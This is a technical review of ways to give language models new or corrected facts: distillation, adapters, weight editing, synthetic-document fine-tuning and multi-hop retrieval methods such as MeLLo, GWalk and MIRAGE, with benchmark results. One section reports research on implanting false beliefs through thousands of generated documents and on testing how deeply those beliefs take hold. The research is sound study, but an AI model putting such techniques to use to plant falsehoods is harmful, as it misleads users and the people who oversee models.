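Distillation scored within 4 points of retrieval on questions about single documents but 12 points behind it on multi-hop questions. The distilled model had learned most of the facts but had more trouble combining them without the text. It did best with retrieval added, so the training had not taught it to ignore its prompt. The test documents mostly supplied missing information, and the researchers did not choose them to contradict what the models had learned, so the scores provide little evidence about how well distillation replaces a firmly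 held answer.

The 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.5% on the Amazon questions when it taught itself, but only 81.7% when the larger Qwen2.5-72B taught it. The researchers suggest that some of the student's training went into copying the larger model's style.

Distillation also caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after distillation and to 31.9% after fine-tuning on written answers. The distilled model scored 37.2% when the researchers also trained it to keep its original predictions on unrelated requests.

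### Letting the student write its own answers

A student model trained on fixed answers only learns to predict the next word of text written before training. After training, it has to continue from its own words, which may differ from those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer during training and the teacher supplies probabilities for each word. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to move information from a prompt into the weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a version of it on new skills and on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. It was more accurate than fine-tuning on fixed answers and caused much less forgetting.

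On-policy distillation is slow because the student learns little from much of the text it generates. Suppose the student begins an answer with "Rishi Sunak". The teacher gives that name a much lower probability than the student does. But once the name is part of the answer, the teacher's and student's predictions for the rest of the sentence may be similar, so the remaining words carry little information about the correction.

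Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, let the teacher take over at such points. The student writes by default, but if the two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the teacher writes the next token. In this example it would write "Keir", and the student would continue. As the student learns, the teacher takes over less often.

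On the disaster articles, this method matched the accuracy of on-policy distillation with 38% fewer training tokens. On chemistry questions, it reached the same accuracy with 69% fewer tokens and in about 130 minutes instead of 414, though it used a second GPU to run the teacher model.

Talaei and colleagues also measured forgetting after training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry. The third column gives the average change, in points, across six general tests. The last column gives the score on one of those tests, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

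| Who writes the training answers | Chemistry | General tests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.2 | 0 | 72.9 |
| Teacher | 65.3 | −6.65 | 48.4 |
| Student | 71.0 | −4.47 | 49.5 |
| Student, with the teacher taking over | 73.5 | −1.38 | 66.8 |

Most of the average loss came from the instruction test, so the damage was narrower than the average suggests. The damage also varied by model, and all the methods caused little forgetting in Qwen3-4B. This experiment taught the models a skill, and teaching them facts may cause a different pattern of damage.

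### Small adapters made from single documents

Training one model on many documents makes it difficult to remove or replace a single document later. Parametric retrieval instead trains a separate small LoRA adapter for each document. The training text consists of rewordings of the document and questions about it, both written by the model. When a user asks a question, a search program selects the relevant documents, adds their adapters together and attaches the result to the model. The model then answers from a prompt that contains only the question.

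Earlier studies reported that adapters worked better than putting the retrieved text in the prompt. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the scoring had favoured the adapters. The studies used F1, which penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "Keir Starmer" and a model replies "The prime minister in September 2025 was Keir Starmer", the reply contains both reference words but also seven others, so its F1 is 0.36 instead of the 1.0 that the name alone would score. Models with adapters tended to give shorter answers, so they scored higher even when the longer answers were also correct.

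Tang and colleagues instead had a judge model check whether each reply contained the right answer. By this measure, adapters alone didn't consistently beat text in the prompt. They preserved the general meaning of a document but lost details, and were much worse at combining evidence from several documents. Adapters and text together gave the best results overall, including on multi-hop questions.

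Using an adapter with the document in the prompt also made models follow the document more faithfully when it contradicted what they had learned. An adapter can therefore help a model follow a correction in its prompt, even if the adapter is a poor replacement for the text. However, the prompt is no shorter, and each document needs its own adapter, which works only with the model it was trained on. A newer variant uses a second network to generate adapters directly from documents, which avoids a separate training run for each document.

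### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing calculates a change to the part of a network that appears to store a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. It treats a feed-forward layer as a table that maps keys to values. The key is the network's internal representation of a subject, such as "the UK prime minister", and the value is an output that makes a particular answer more likely. ROME finds a value that makes the new answer more likely, then changes the layer so that the subject's key produces that value.

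In simplified form, if W is the layer's weight matrix, k the key and v the new value, the edit is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key j, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀj)/(kᵀk), so the effect depends on how much j overlaps with k. The full method also uses statistics from ordinary text to limit the effect on other facts. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the changes over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

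The formula helps explain why editing a fact often doesn't change the model's answers about what follows from it. The question "Which office does Keir Starmer hold?" has Starmer as its subject, and his key may overlap little with the key for "the UK prime minister". The model may also have learned separately that the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty, and an edit to the prime minister's name needn't change that. Park and colleagues note that edited models often reason incoherently on multi-hop questions.

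Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested AlphaEdit, a newer method that aims to leave other knowledge unchanged. To implant detailed false stories in Llama 3.3 70B, they split each story into single-sentence edits. The edited models did poorly on almost every test and often learned one part of a story without the rest. Adding more edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

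The task was hard for AlphaEdit. The method computes its key from the subject's representation at the subject's last token, which also reflects the preceding words in the sentence. Longer sentences therefore make the key less precise, but shorter ones may not show how the claims fit together. A change of office-holder suits the format better than a long story, but its consequences still have to follow from the edit.

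### Documents written as if the fact were true

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a claim as true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

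They tested 24 false claims, in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

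The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact from the original training. They tested whether models used the claims in practical tasks, causal reasoning and rough estimates. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

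Synthetic documents worked well on most of these tests, except when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. Claims given in a prompt also affected tasks and reasoning, but models often abandoned those claims when challenged. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering, but this did little to weaken the implanted claims.

A model can use an implanted claim in one setting and reject it in another. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. A tester who set only physics problems would have concluded that the training had worked.

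The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish true from false statements using a model's internal representations. In the strictest version, the classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Starmer's appointment is more like these events than like the gravity claim, which is encouraging for anyone correcting ordinary facts. A true correction should also be easier to maintain, because other evidence supports it.

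With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on many kinds of document instead of paraphrases of the same description made little difference to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance when the model had to use the claim indirectly. Paraphrases may therefore be enough for a model that only has to state a fact, but a model that has to apply the fact needs training text that uses it in different situations.

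This training has side effects. Models trained without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each document sometimes mentioned the implanted claim when answering questions only distantly related to it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also cites evidence that synthetic document training damages models' capabilities and makes their preferences less consistent.

Each new set of claims also needs its own training run. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a marked section of the prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they then put new claims in that section and counted how often the model used them without mentioning the prompt as the source. The rate was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after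 training on 10,000.

The original model's starting rate was low partly because the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned where the claim came from, and the model almost always did this when it used a claim. Most people supplying a correction would have no reason to object to that. The trained model was easier to talk out of a claim than one trained on that claim alone. But the shared training mostly preserved the model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, which training on a single claim damaged.

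### When training costs less than prompting

A fact in the prompt costs a little on every query, while training has a larger cost at the start. If training costs F, the fact adds t tokens to each prompt and each token costs p, then prompting costs q × t × p over q queries. The two costs are equal when:

q = F / (t × p)

Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the 40,000 documents for one claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, and estimated that using GPT-4.1 nano would cost about $16. Neither figure includes training. Kujanpää and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 24 hours on one GPU for each set of about 200 documents.

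The figures in the table are illustrative: F is $100, and the ordinary price is $1 per million prompt tokens. Many providers charge less for caching, which means saving the computation for the start of a prompt and reusing it for later prompts that begin with the same text. The cached price here is one tenth of the ordinary price.

| Text added to the prompt | Price per million tokens | Added cost per query | Queries before training pays |
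|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, 20 tokens | $1.00 | $0.00002 | 5,000,000 |
| One sentence in a cached prompt | $0.10 | $0.000002 | 50,000,000 |
| A document, 5,000 tokens | $1.00 | $0.005 | 20,000 |
| The same document, cached | $0.10 | $0.0005 | 200,000 |

Cutting p to a tenth multiplies the required number of queries by ten. Caching helps most with a fixed system prompt that comes before every question, and less with retrieval, where the added text changes with each question. A provider may also charge for storing the cached text, which reduces the saving.

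If the trained model costs an extra s per query, training saves only t × p − s each time, and the formula becomes q = F / (t × p − s). If s is at least t × p, training never recovers its cost. In the single-sentence case, a surcharge of 0.002 cents per query cancels the saving.

Training also pays for itself only if the fact stays true long enough. Starmer was prime minister for 745 days. At the uncached price, a one-sentence correction trained into a model on his first day would have needed about 6,700 queries a day to recover its cost before Burnham replaced him. A large service could easily reach that, but it would have to pay for training again when the prime minister changed or when it moved to a new model. This calculation applies only if both methods work equally well, so a developer should compare their accuracy before their costs.

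## Retrieving facts for multi-hop questions

A developer with thousands of corrections can't put them all in every prompt, and fine-tuning would mean retraining the model whenever one changed. Retrieval avoids both problems, but it is harder for multi-hop questions because the facts needed for later steps depend on the answers to earlier ones.

### How one changed fact affects a whole chain

The question about the prime minister's spouse shows how far a single change can reach:

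| Step | With Sunak | With Starmer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer |
| Where was the spouse born? | Hubli | London |
| In which country is that? | India | United Kingdom |

All four answers change, but only the first row contains a correction. Akshata Murty is still Sunak's wife, and she was born in Hubli. The model's knowledge about her is correct but no longer relevant to the question, so a developer can't find the affected answers by looking for false statements.

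Errors also accumulate along a chain. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three steps of a chain right 73% of the time and all four steps of a longer one 66% of the time. Feng and colleagues looked for this pattern in models that had the missing facts in their prompts. When a model's reasoning failed to reflect required facts, they classed the first as a direct failure and any later ones as error propagation. Direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, depending on the type of problem, and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%. The error propagation figures probably overstate the effect of early errors, because they include every later failure, whether or not the first one caused it.

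A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly despite getting an intermediate step wrong. Sunak and Starmer both studied at Oxford, so a model that still names Sunak as prime minister will give the right answer when asked where the prime minister studied. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is correct.

### Recalling an edit without using it

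*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name to test whether edited models can use their new facts. In its opening example, a model is updated to say that Rishi Sunak, who has since left office, is the UK prime minister. The model's answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" should then change too.

The questions follow chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database. The changes to these facts are invented in one part of the benchmark and real in another. Each question has three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. Even with this lenient scoring, a model edited with MEMIT answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions, although it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts when asked for them directly.

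### MeLLo on the prime minister question

*MQuAKE* also proposed an alternative called MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the changed facts as sentences. MeLLo has the model split the question into sub-questions and searches the store for each one. Worked examples in the prompt show the model what to write. Searching the store with the whole question would not work well. For example, "Where was the prime minister's spouse born?" doesn't contain the name Starmer, so it has little in common with a stored sentence about Victoria Starmer.

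Suppose the store contains the sentence "The UK prime minister is Keir Starmer", along with corrections on other subjects. MeLLo would ideally proceed like this:

| Sub-question | Model's first answer | Nearest stored fact | Answer after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | The UK prime minister is Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer |
| Who is Keir Starmer's spouse? | Victoria Starmer | The UK prime minister is Keir Starmer | Victoria Starmer |
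| Where was Victoria Starmer born? | London | A fact about somebody else | London |

In the first row, the stored fact contradicts the model's answer, so the model replaces that answer. In the other two rows, the stored fact doesn't answer the sub-question, and the model keeps its answer. The second sub-question contains Starmer's name only because the model had already corrected its first answer.

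Each step can go wrong:

- The model may skip the sub-questions and answer "Hubli" at once, so that no search takes place.
- Its first answer may be a guess. If it doesn't know where Victoria Starmer was born and the store doesn't say, nothing will correct the guess.
- The search may return the wrong fact. It always returns the nearest sentence, even when the store contains nothing relevant.
- The model may misjudge the comparison. It can keep "Sunak" despite the stored fact, or replace "London" with the birthplace of another person with a similar name.
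- It may stop too early or repeat a sub-question it has already answered.

The search becomes less reliable as the store of facts grows. In *MQuAKE*'s tests, retrieval accuracy fell from 88.1% with the smallest store to 59.7% with the largest. Even when MeLLo retrieved all the facts it needed, it gave the right final answer only 73.1% of the time, so better search alone would not have fixed all its errors. On TRACK's encyclopedia questions, MeLLo also did far worse with Qwen-3 models than writing the facts in the prompt.

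In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that methods of this kind often fail on facts that have not changed. The store contains only edits, so a sub-question about an unchanged fact has no correct match, and the model may adopt an unrelated edit instead. In a real application, most sub-questions would be about unchanged facts. MeLLo also depends on the model following the format of its examples. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored below 1%, apparently because the model did not follow that format.

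Their alternative, GWalk, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United Kingdom – head of government – Keir Starmer". It first searches for the subject and then for the relation, ignoring matches below a set similarity. If it finds a match, it uses the stored object as the answer; otherwise, it uses the model's own answer. A search for Victoria Starmer's birthplace would find no stored fact with her as the subject, so the model would answer from memory without seeing an irrelevant fact.

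With Vicuna-7B, an older open model, GWalk answered 57.4% of the questions in a corrected version of the benchmark, and MeLLo answered 14.6%. The two methods also split questions differently, so the search may not explain the whole gap.

### Errors in the benchmark and in the store

Zhong and colleagues had to correct MQuAKE because an edit made for one question could change the right answer to another. For example, one edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while the expected answer to another question is based on his real citizenship. When the store contained the edits for all 3,000 questions in the most widely used part of the benchmark, 998 had expected answers that conflicted with edits for other questions. In 672 cases, all three wordings of the question also left out a step. One asks for the theologian Albert Mohler's religion when it should ask for his employer's.

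These errors made the differences between methods look smaller. On the original questions, GWalk scored 36.1% and MeLLo 14.4%. Correcting the questions raised GWalk's score by 21 points and hardly changed MeLLo's. The MQuAKE team has since released its own corrected version of the 3,000 questions, which fixes the contradictions between edits but not the missing steps.

A developer's store can contain contradictions too. When Burnham replaced Starmer, a developer who had stored "The UK prime minister is Keir Starmer" might have added a sentence about Burnham without deleting the old one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the effect of such outdated entries on an agent's memory. Conflicts among stored texts can occur without multi-hop reasoning.

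Accuracy was between 12% and 26%, depending on how much text the search returned, when the memory held an older version of the fact, and between 88% and 100% when it didn't. For all 74 questions with an older version, the prompt contained both versions, so the search had found the new fact and the model had failed to use it. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the model could answer 19 of the 26 other questions without any memory. Still, deleting an outdated fact when adding its replacement is an easy precaution.

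### Combining a supplied premise with remembered facts

Even a perfect search usually retrieves only some of the facts needed to answer a multi-hop question, so the model has to combine them with facts it remembers. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) studies this with questions such as "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

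In the main experiment, models received a premise about cause and effect and had to say whether one event would cause another. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. The models were GPT-4o with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 with extended thinking, and a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 worked examples. The figures below are approximate.

| The premise | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
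|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | 90% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |

Models struggled most when they had to give up a fact they had learned, and 160 examples did little to help. They did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect, so having an extra sentence in the prompt alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

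However, the near-chance scores aren't a reliable estimate of how often ordinary corrections fail. When a model answers that heavy rain doesn't "logically cause" cactus growth, the fault may lie in the question, since more desert doesn't necessarily mean more cacti. The premises were also suppositions that nobody believed. Starmer's appointment, by contrast, is a believable change, and the question about his wife's birthplace has one clear answer. The experiment is better evidence that contradictions are harder for models than additions.

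To examine what fine-tuning does, Yamin and colleagues used small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained them on an artificial set of linked facts until the models could combine two facts in ways they had not seen in training. They then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of three kinds of question. The premise changed the first link in the chain in one kind, changed the last link in another, and was irrelevant in the third.

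The models first learned to repeat whatever name the premise supplied. This gives the right answer when the premise changes the last link, as in the Eiffel Tower example, where the premise contains the answer, "Italy". It fails when the premise changes the first link. On the prime minister question, which asks for a birthplace, a model using this shortcut would answer "Keir Starmer". Further training weakened the shortcut, but the models never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, even though these were a third of the training questions.

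The same models quickly learned another new task, writing out both steps of a chain without any changed premise, and scored 100% on it, so further training alone did not cause the failure. The failure seems to come from having to learn when a premise should replace a stored fact and when it should not. Mixing the questions with changed premises into the original training solved the problem, with accuracy approaching 100% even on the hardest kind. Few developers can repeat a model's original training, so this fix is mainly useful to the companies that build the models.

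### What a gain from supervised fine-tuning means

Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval mostly used questions about single facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on multi-hop questions, using three older models of about 7 billion parameters. Some of the questions came from QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options each. The others were more than 10,000 new four-option questions about events in the United States in 2024, which happened after the models were trained.

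They tested unsupervised fine-tuning on plain text, such as Wikipedia articles about the events, and supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the 2024 events, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
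| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The order was the same on QASC, where supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 34–46% to 78–87%, depending on the model and the scientific field.

The experiment can't show that supervised training is the best way to teach a model new facts, because a model can also improve on such a test by learning how to answer multiple-choice questions or recognize patterns in the program-written questions. For instance, if correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a model could learn to pick the longest.

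The design doesn't separate these explanations. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions from the same short passages. Yang and colleagues trained models on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested them on GPT-4's, so a training question could state a fact that a test question needed. The supervised models also had a new output layer that chose directly among the options, while the other models had to predict the letter of the right option, which models without instruction tuning often do badly.

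Some evidence suggests that learning the task mattered more. Yang and colleagues placed their LoRA matrices only in the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only those layers, their model learned just 1% of the new facts. If the same limit applied here, it would help explain why unsupervised training achieved so little, and make it unlikely that supervised training succeeded by storing thousands of facts. On QASC, too, the models gained almost nothing from a science corpus of 17 million sentences until they saw questions.

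A cleaner test would train a model on questions about other events and then measure how much it improves on these. Tang and colleagues ran such a control in their study of document adapters. They trained one adapter on 400 mixed examples to teach the task in general, then added it to models that had the right passages in their prompts. On one multi-hop test, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28.3% to 47.3%. In the five other combinations of model and test, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 9.3. Practice at the task can therefore improve scores substantially without adding facts about the question, but it doesn't always.

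The same study shows that facts in the weights may account for little of a multi-hop gain. Tang and colleagues wrote multi-hop questions about news from 2025 and supplied the correct passages, so search errors could not affect the results.

| Model | No passages | Passages in adapters | Passages in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.3 | 14.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.7 | 11.0 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
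| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0 | 19.0 | 65.7 | 74.3 |

Training the largest model on the passages raised its score by one point when it answered without the text and by almost nine when it answered with the text. A team that already uses retrieval might therefore gain more from training a model to use retrieved text than from training it on the facts. Yang and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning and retrieval together.

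Their retrieval task was also easier than MeLLo's. They wrote each question from a single passage of about 200 tokens, so one successful search could find every fact in the chain. The prime minister question may need facts from three separate pages, and the model can't search for the second fact until it has the first one right.

### MIRAGE and the choice between memory and retrieval

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIRAGE* that a model answering a multi-hop question needs to treat conflicting and unknown facts differently. They label each step by whether the supplied fact agrees with the model's memory, conflicts with it or is unknown to the model. They label the whole question unknown if any step is unknown, and otherwise conflicting if any step conflicts.

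The NEXUS benchmark has 2,639 conflicting questions and 461 unknown ones. None of these questions tests a true correction. For the conflicting questions, a language model changed facts that the tested model had gotten right, for example by replacing one Chinese industry with another in a question about financial risk. The unknown questions all involve invented countries, such as Fyldros, whose capital is Nolvar.

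MIRAGE needs no training. Like MeLLo, it splits the question and searches for each part, but it gives the model the retrieved text before the model first answers. The model then checks whether its answer is relevant to the sub-question. If it is, MIRAGE keeps the answer. If not, MIRAGE prompts the model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. If that probability is at least 0.5, MIRAGE uses the model's own answer. Otherwise, it has the model answer again from the retrieved text.

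Suppose the search has found that Starmer is prime minister, but the model still remembers Sunak:

| First answer | Relevant? | Confidence | Answer MIRAGE uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer | Yes | Not measured | Keir Starmer |
| Rishi Sunak | Yes | Not measured | Rishi Sunak |
| "The Conservative Party" | No | High | Rishi Sunak, from memory |
| "The Conservative Party" | No | Low | Keir Starmer, from the retrieved text |

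The second row is a problem because "Rishi Sunak" is a relevant answer to the question of who is prime minister. The check only tests whether the answer addresses the question, not whether it agrees with the retrieved fact, so an outdated answer can pass without reaching the confidence rule.

In the third row, Xu and colleagues treat high confidence as a sign that the model has favoured its outdated memory over a conflicting supplied fact, and they keep the model's answer for that reason. But their benchmark counts the supplied fact as correct in every conflict, so their explanation is a reason to reject the answer. "The model's own answer" may mean one written with the retrieved text in view, which could already contain the correction. That reading is hard to defend, though, because the published procedure labels this branch "trust memory".

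The evidence for the rule is that confidence averaged 0.77 on conflicting questions and 0.24 on unknown ones. This shows that the measure can usually distinguish a familiar subject from an invented country, but not that the familiar answer is right. The separation is also less clean than the averages suggest. The standard deviation for conflicting questions was about 0.31, so a fair number of them probably scored below 0.5 and were answered from the retrieved text, which made a correct answer more likely.

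The headline result is nevertheless large. With one edit in the store, GPT-4o answered 73.65% of the NEXUS questions with MIRAGE, compared with 52.15% with PokeMQA, an earlier method that also splits questions and searches for edits. With more edits, most of the advantage disappeared:

| Edits in the store | PokeMQA | MIRAGE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 1 question | 52.15 | 73.65 | 21.50 |
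| For 100 questions | 44.23 | 46.98 | 2.75 |
| For all questions | 38.70 | 40.71 | 2.01 |

A store that holds only the edits for a single question hardly tests the search, since there is almost nothing else to find. Most real stores would be closer to the lower rows. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, because the researchers also raised the number of documents retrieved at each step from 1 to 100.

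It is also unclear whether the confidence rule caused the improvement. MIRAGE has a second component, which the researchers describe as a minor addition. It detects when the model skips the sub-questions, repeats one or fails to write the next, and prompts it to continue properly. They tested the two components separately only on GPT-3.5, with these results for one edit and for all edits:

| Method | MQuAKE, one | MQuAKE, all | NEXUS, one | NEXUS, all |
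|---|---|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA | 61.28 | 43.19 | 59.12 | 47.69 |
| With relevance check and confidence rule | 64.01 | 44.08 | 63.23 | 48.46 |
| With repair of broken chains | 67.94 | 45.21 | 63.57 | 49.01 |
| With both | 68.41 | 45.22 | 64.22 | 49.21 |

Repairing broken chains helped more than the confidence rule in every column. With repair in place, adding the rule raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.65 points. The paper reports no error margins, so even the largest of these gains could be due to chance. Skipped sub-questions were the most common fault in the chains, at 42.3%, which suggests that much of the benefit of repair came from making the model work through the steps.

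Many of the correct answers also came from faulty reasoning chains. On MQuAKE with one edit, Qwen2-7B with MIRAGE answered 73.28% of questions correctly, but its hop-wise accuracy was only 35.55%. If that figure follows PokeMQA's definition, more than half of the correct answers came from chains with at least one wrong or unreadable step.

Xu and colleagues did not test the reverse of their rule, or a version that always prefers the retrieved fact. GWalk is close to the second option, because it replaces the model's answer with a stored fact whenever that fact matches the sub-question well enough, regardless of the model's confidence. This is the safer choice for a store of trusted corrections, because the facts that most need correcting include those the model answers with high confidence.

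## Prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval compared on the same questions

Most of the studies so far tested one or two methods, each on its own questions. TRACK, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, supplies the same missing facts by prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval, and asks the same 1,500 questions each time. Facts in the prompt greatly improved the multi-hop answers of the Qwen and GPT models but not those of the Llama models, and they made little difference in code and mathematics. Fine-tuning and retrieval hardly helped. The design of the test probably influenced several of these results as much as the methods did.

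### How TRACK supplies the facts

For the 500 multi-hop questions, a program picked chains of two to six linked facts from Wikidata in September 2025 and turned each chain into a question. The 500 coding problems come from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, and their facts describe the library functions that the reference solutions call. The 500 mathematics problems come from PRM800K, a set of problems with step-by-step solutions. A language model rewrote the steps as facts.

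The probing stage identifies the facts that each model lacks. Feng and colleagues then supply them in four ways:

- Appending puts the facts in the prompt after the question. (In early tests this worked better than putting them before it.)
- Appending with extended thinking uses the same prompt but lets the model reason at length first.
- Fine-tuning trains LoRA matrices on the facts, then asks the question without them.
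- MeLLo keeps the facts in a store and searches it for each sub-question.

The baseline is the closed-book condition. The appending prompt tells the model to update its knowledge if the supplied facts conflict with it. Before each model answers, the prompt also shows it a solved example of propagation, in which the user says that Starmer is prime minister and the reply adds from memory that he is married to Victoria Starmer.

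### Three scores for one reply

TRACK scores the final answer and the reasoning separately. Answer pass requires a correct final answer. Full knowledge entailment requires the reply to entail every fact the question needs, including those the model already knew. (A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is.) Holistic pass requires both. On the question of where the prime minister's spouse was born, different replies would score as follows:

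| Reply | Answer pass | Entailment | Holistic pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer, Victoria Starmer, London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sunak, Akshata Murty, Hubli | No | No | No |
| "London", with no steps | Yes | No | No |
| All three facts, but "Victoria Starmer" as the final answer | No | Yes | No |

The third reply could come from a model that used the correction without writing it down, or from a lucky guess. Both count as failures under holistic pass. The metric also limits closed-book scores, because a model can seldom state a fact it lacks. GPT-4.1-mini lacked at least one fact for 363 of the 500 multi-hop questions, so its closed-book holistic pass should be about 27% at most. The actual figure was 22.9%, although the model gave the right answer 49.8% of the time. A large gain in holistic pass therefore partly measures whether a model repeats the facts in its prompt.

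GPT-5-mini judges the entailment. For code, it checks whether the program calls each required function with valid arguments. The paper describes scoring the programs with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. According to an appendix, however, the researchers had trouble building the test environments, so the code scores are GPT-5-mini's predictions of whether each program would pass.

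### Results when each question gets only its own missing facts

The table gives holistic pass on the multi-hop questions, in percent. Feng and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or MeLLo on the OpenAI models.

| Model | Closed-book | Appended | Appended, with thinking | Fine-tuned | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.9 | 1.1 | – | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5.3 | 7.3 | – | 7.4 | 7.3 |
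| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | – | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 (o4-mini) | – | – |

Appending raised the scores of all three Qwen models by at least 67 points and that of GPT-4.1-mini by 48. The only other method with gains close to these was appending with thinking, in the larger Qwen models and o4-mini.

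Qwen-3 1.7B, the smallest Qwen model, scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini, mainly because it more often wrote out every fact, which was needed to meet the entailment requirement. On final answers alone, the two were close, with Qwen-3 1.7B at 90.9% and GPT-4.1-mini at 93.7%.

In code and mathematics, appending made little difference to holistic pass:

| Model | Code, closed-book | Code, appended | Mathematics, closed-book | Mathematics, appended |
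|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 5.7 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 15.3 | 16.8 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.4 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 24.7 | 28.2 | 63.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

Most of these scores have a 95% confidence interval of three to four points either way. Only GPT-4.1-mini's gain in mathematics clearly exceeds that. Fine-tuning never changed a score in either subject by more than these margins.

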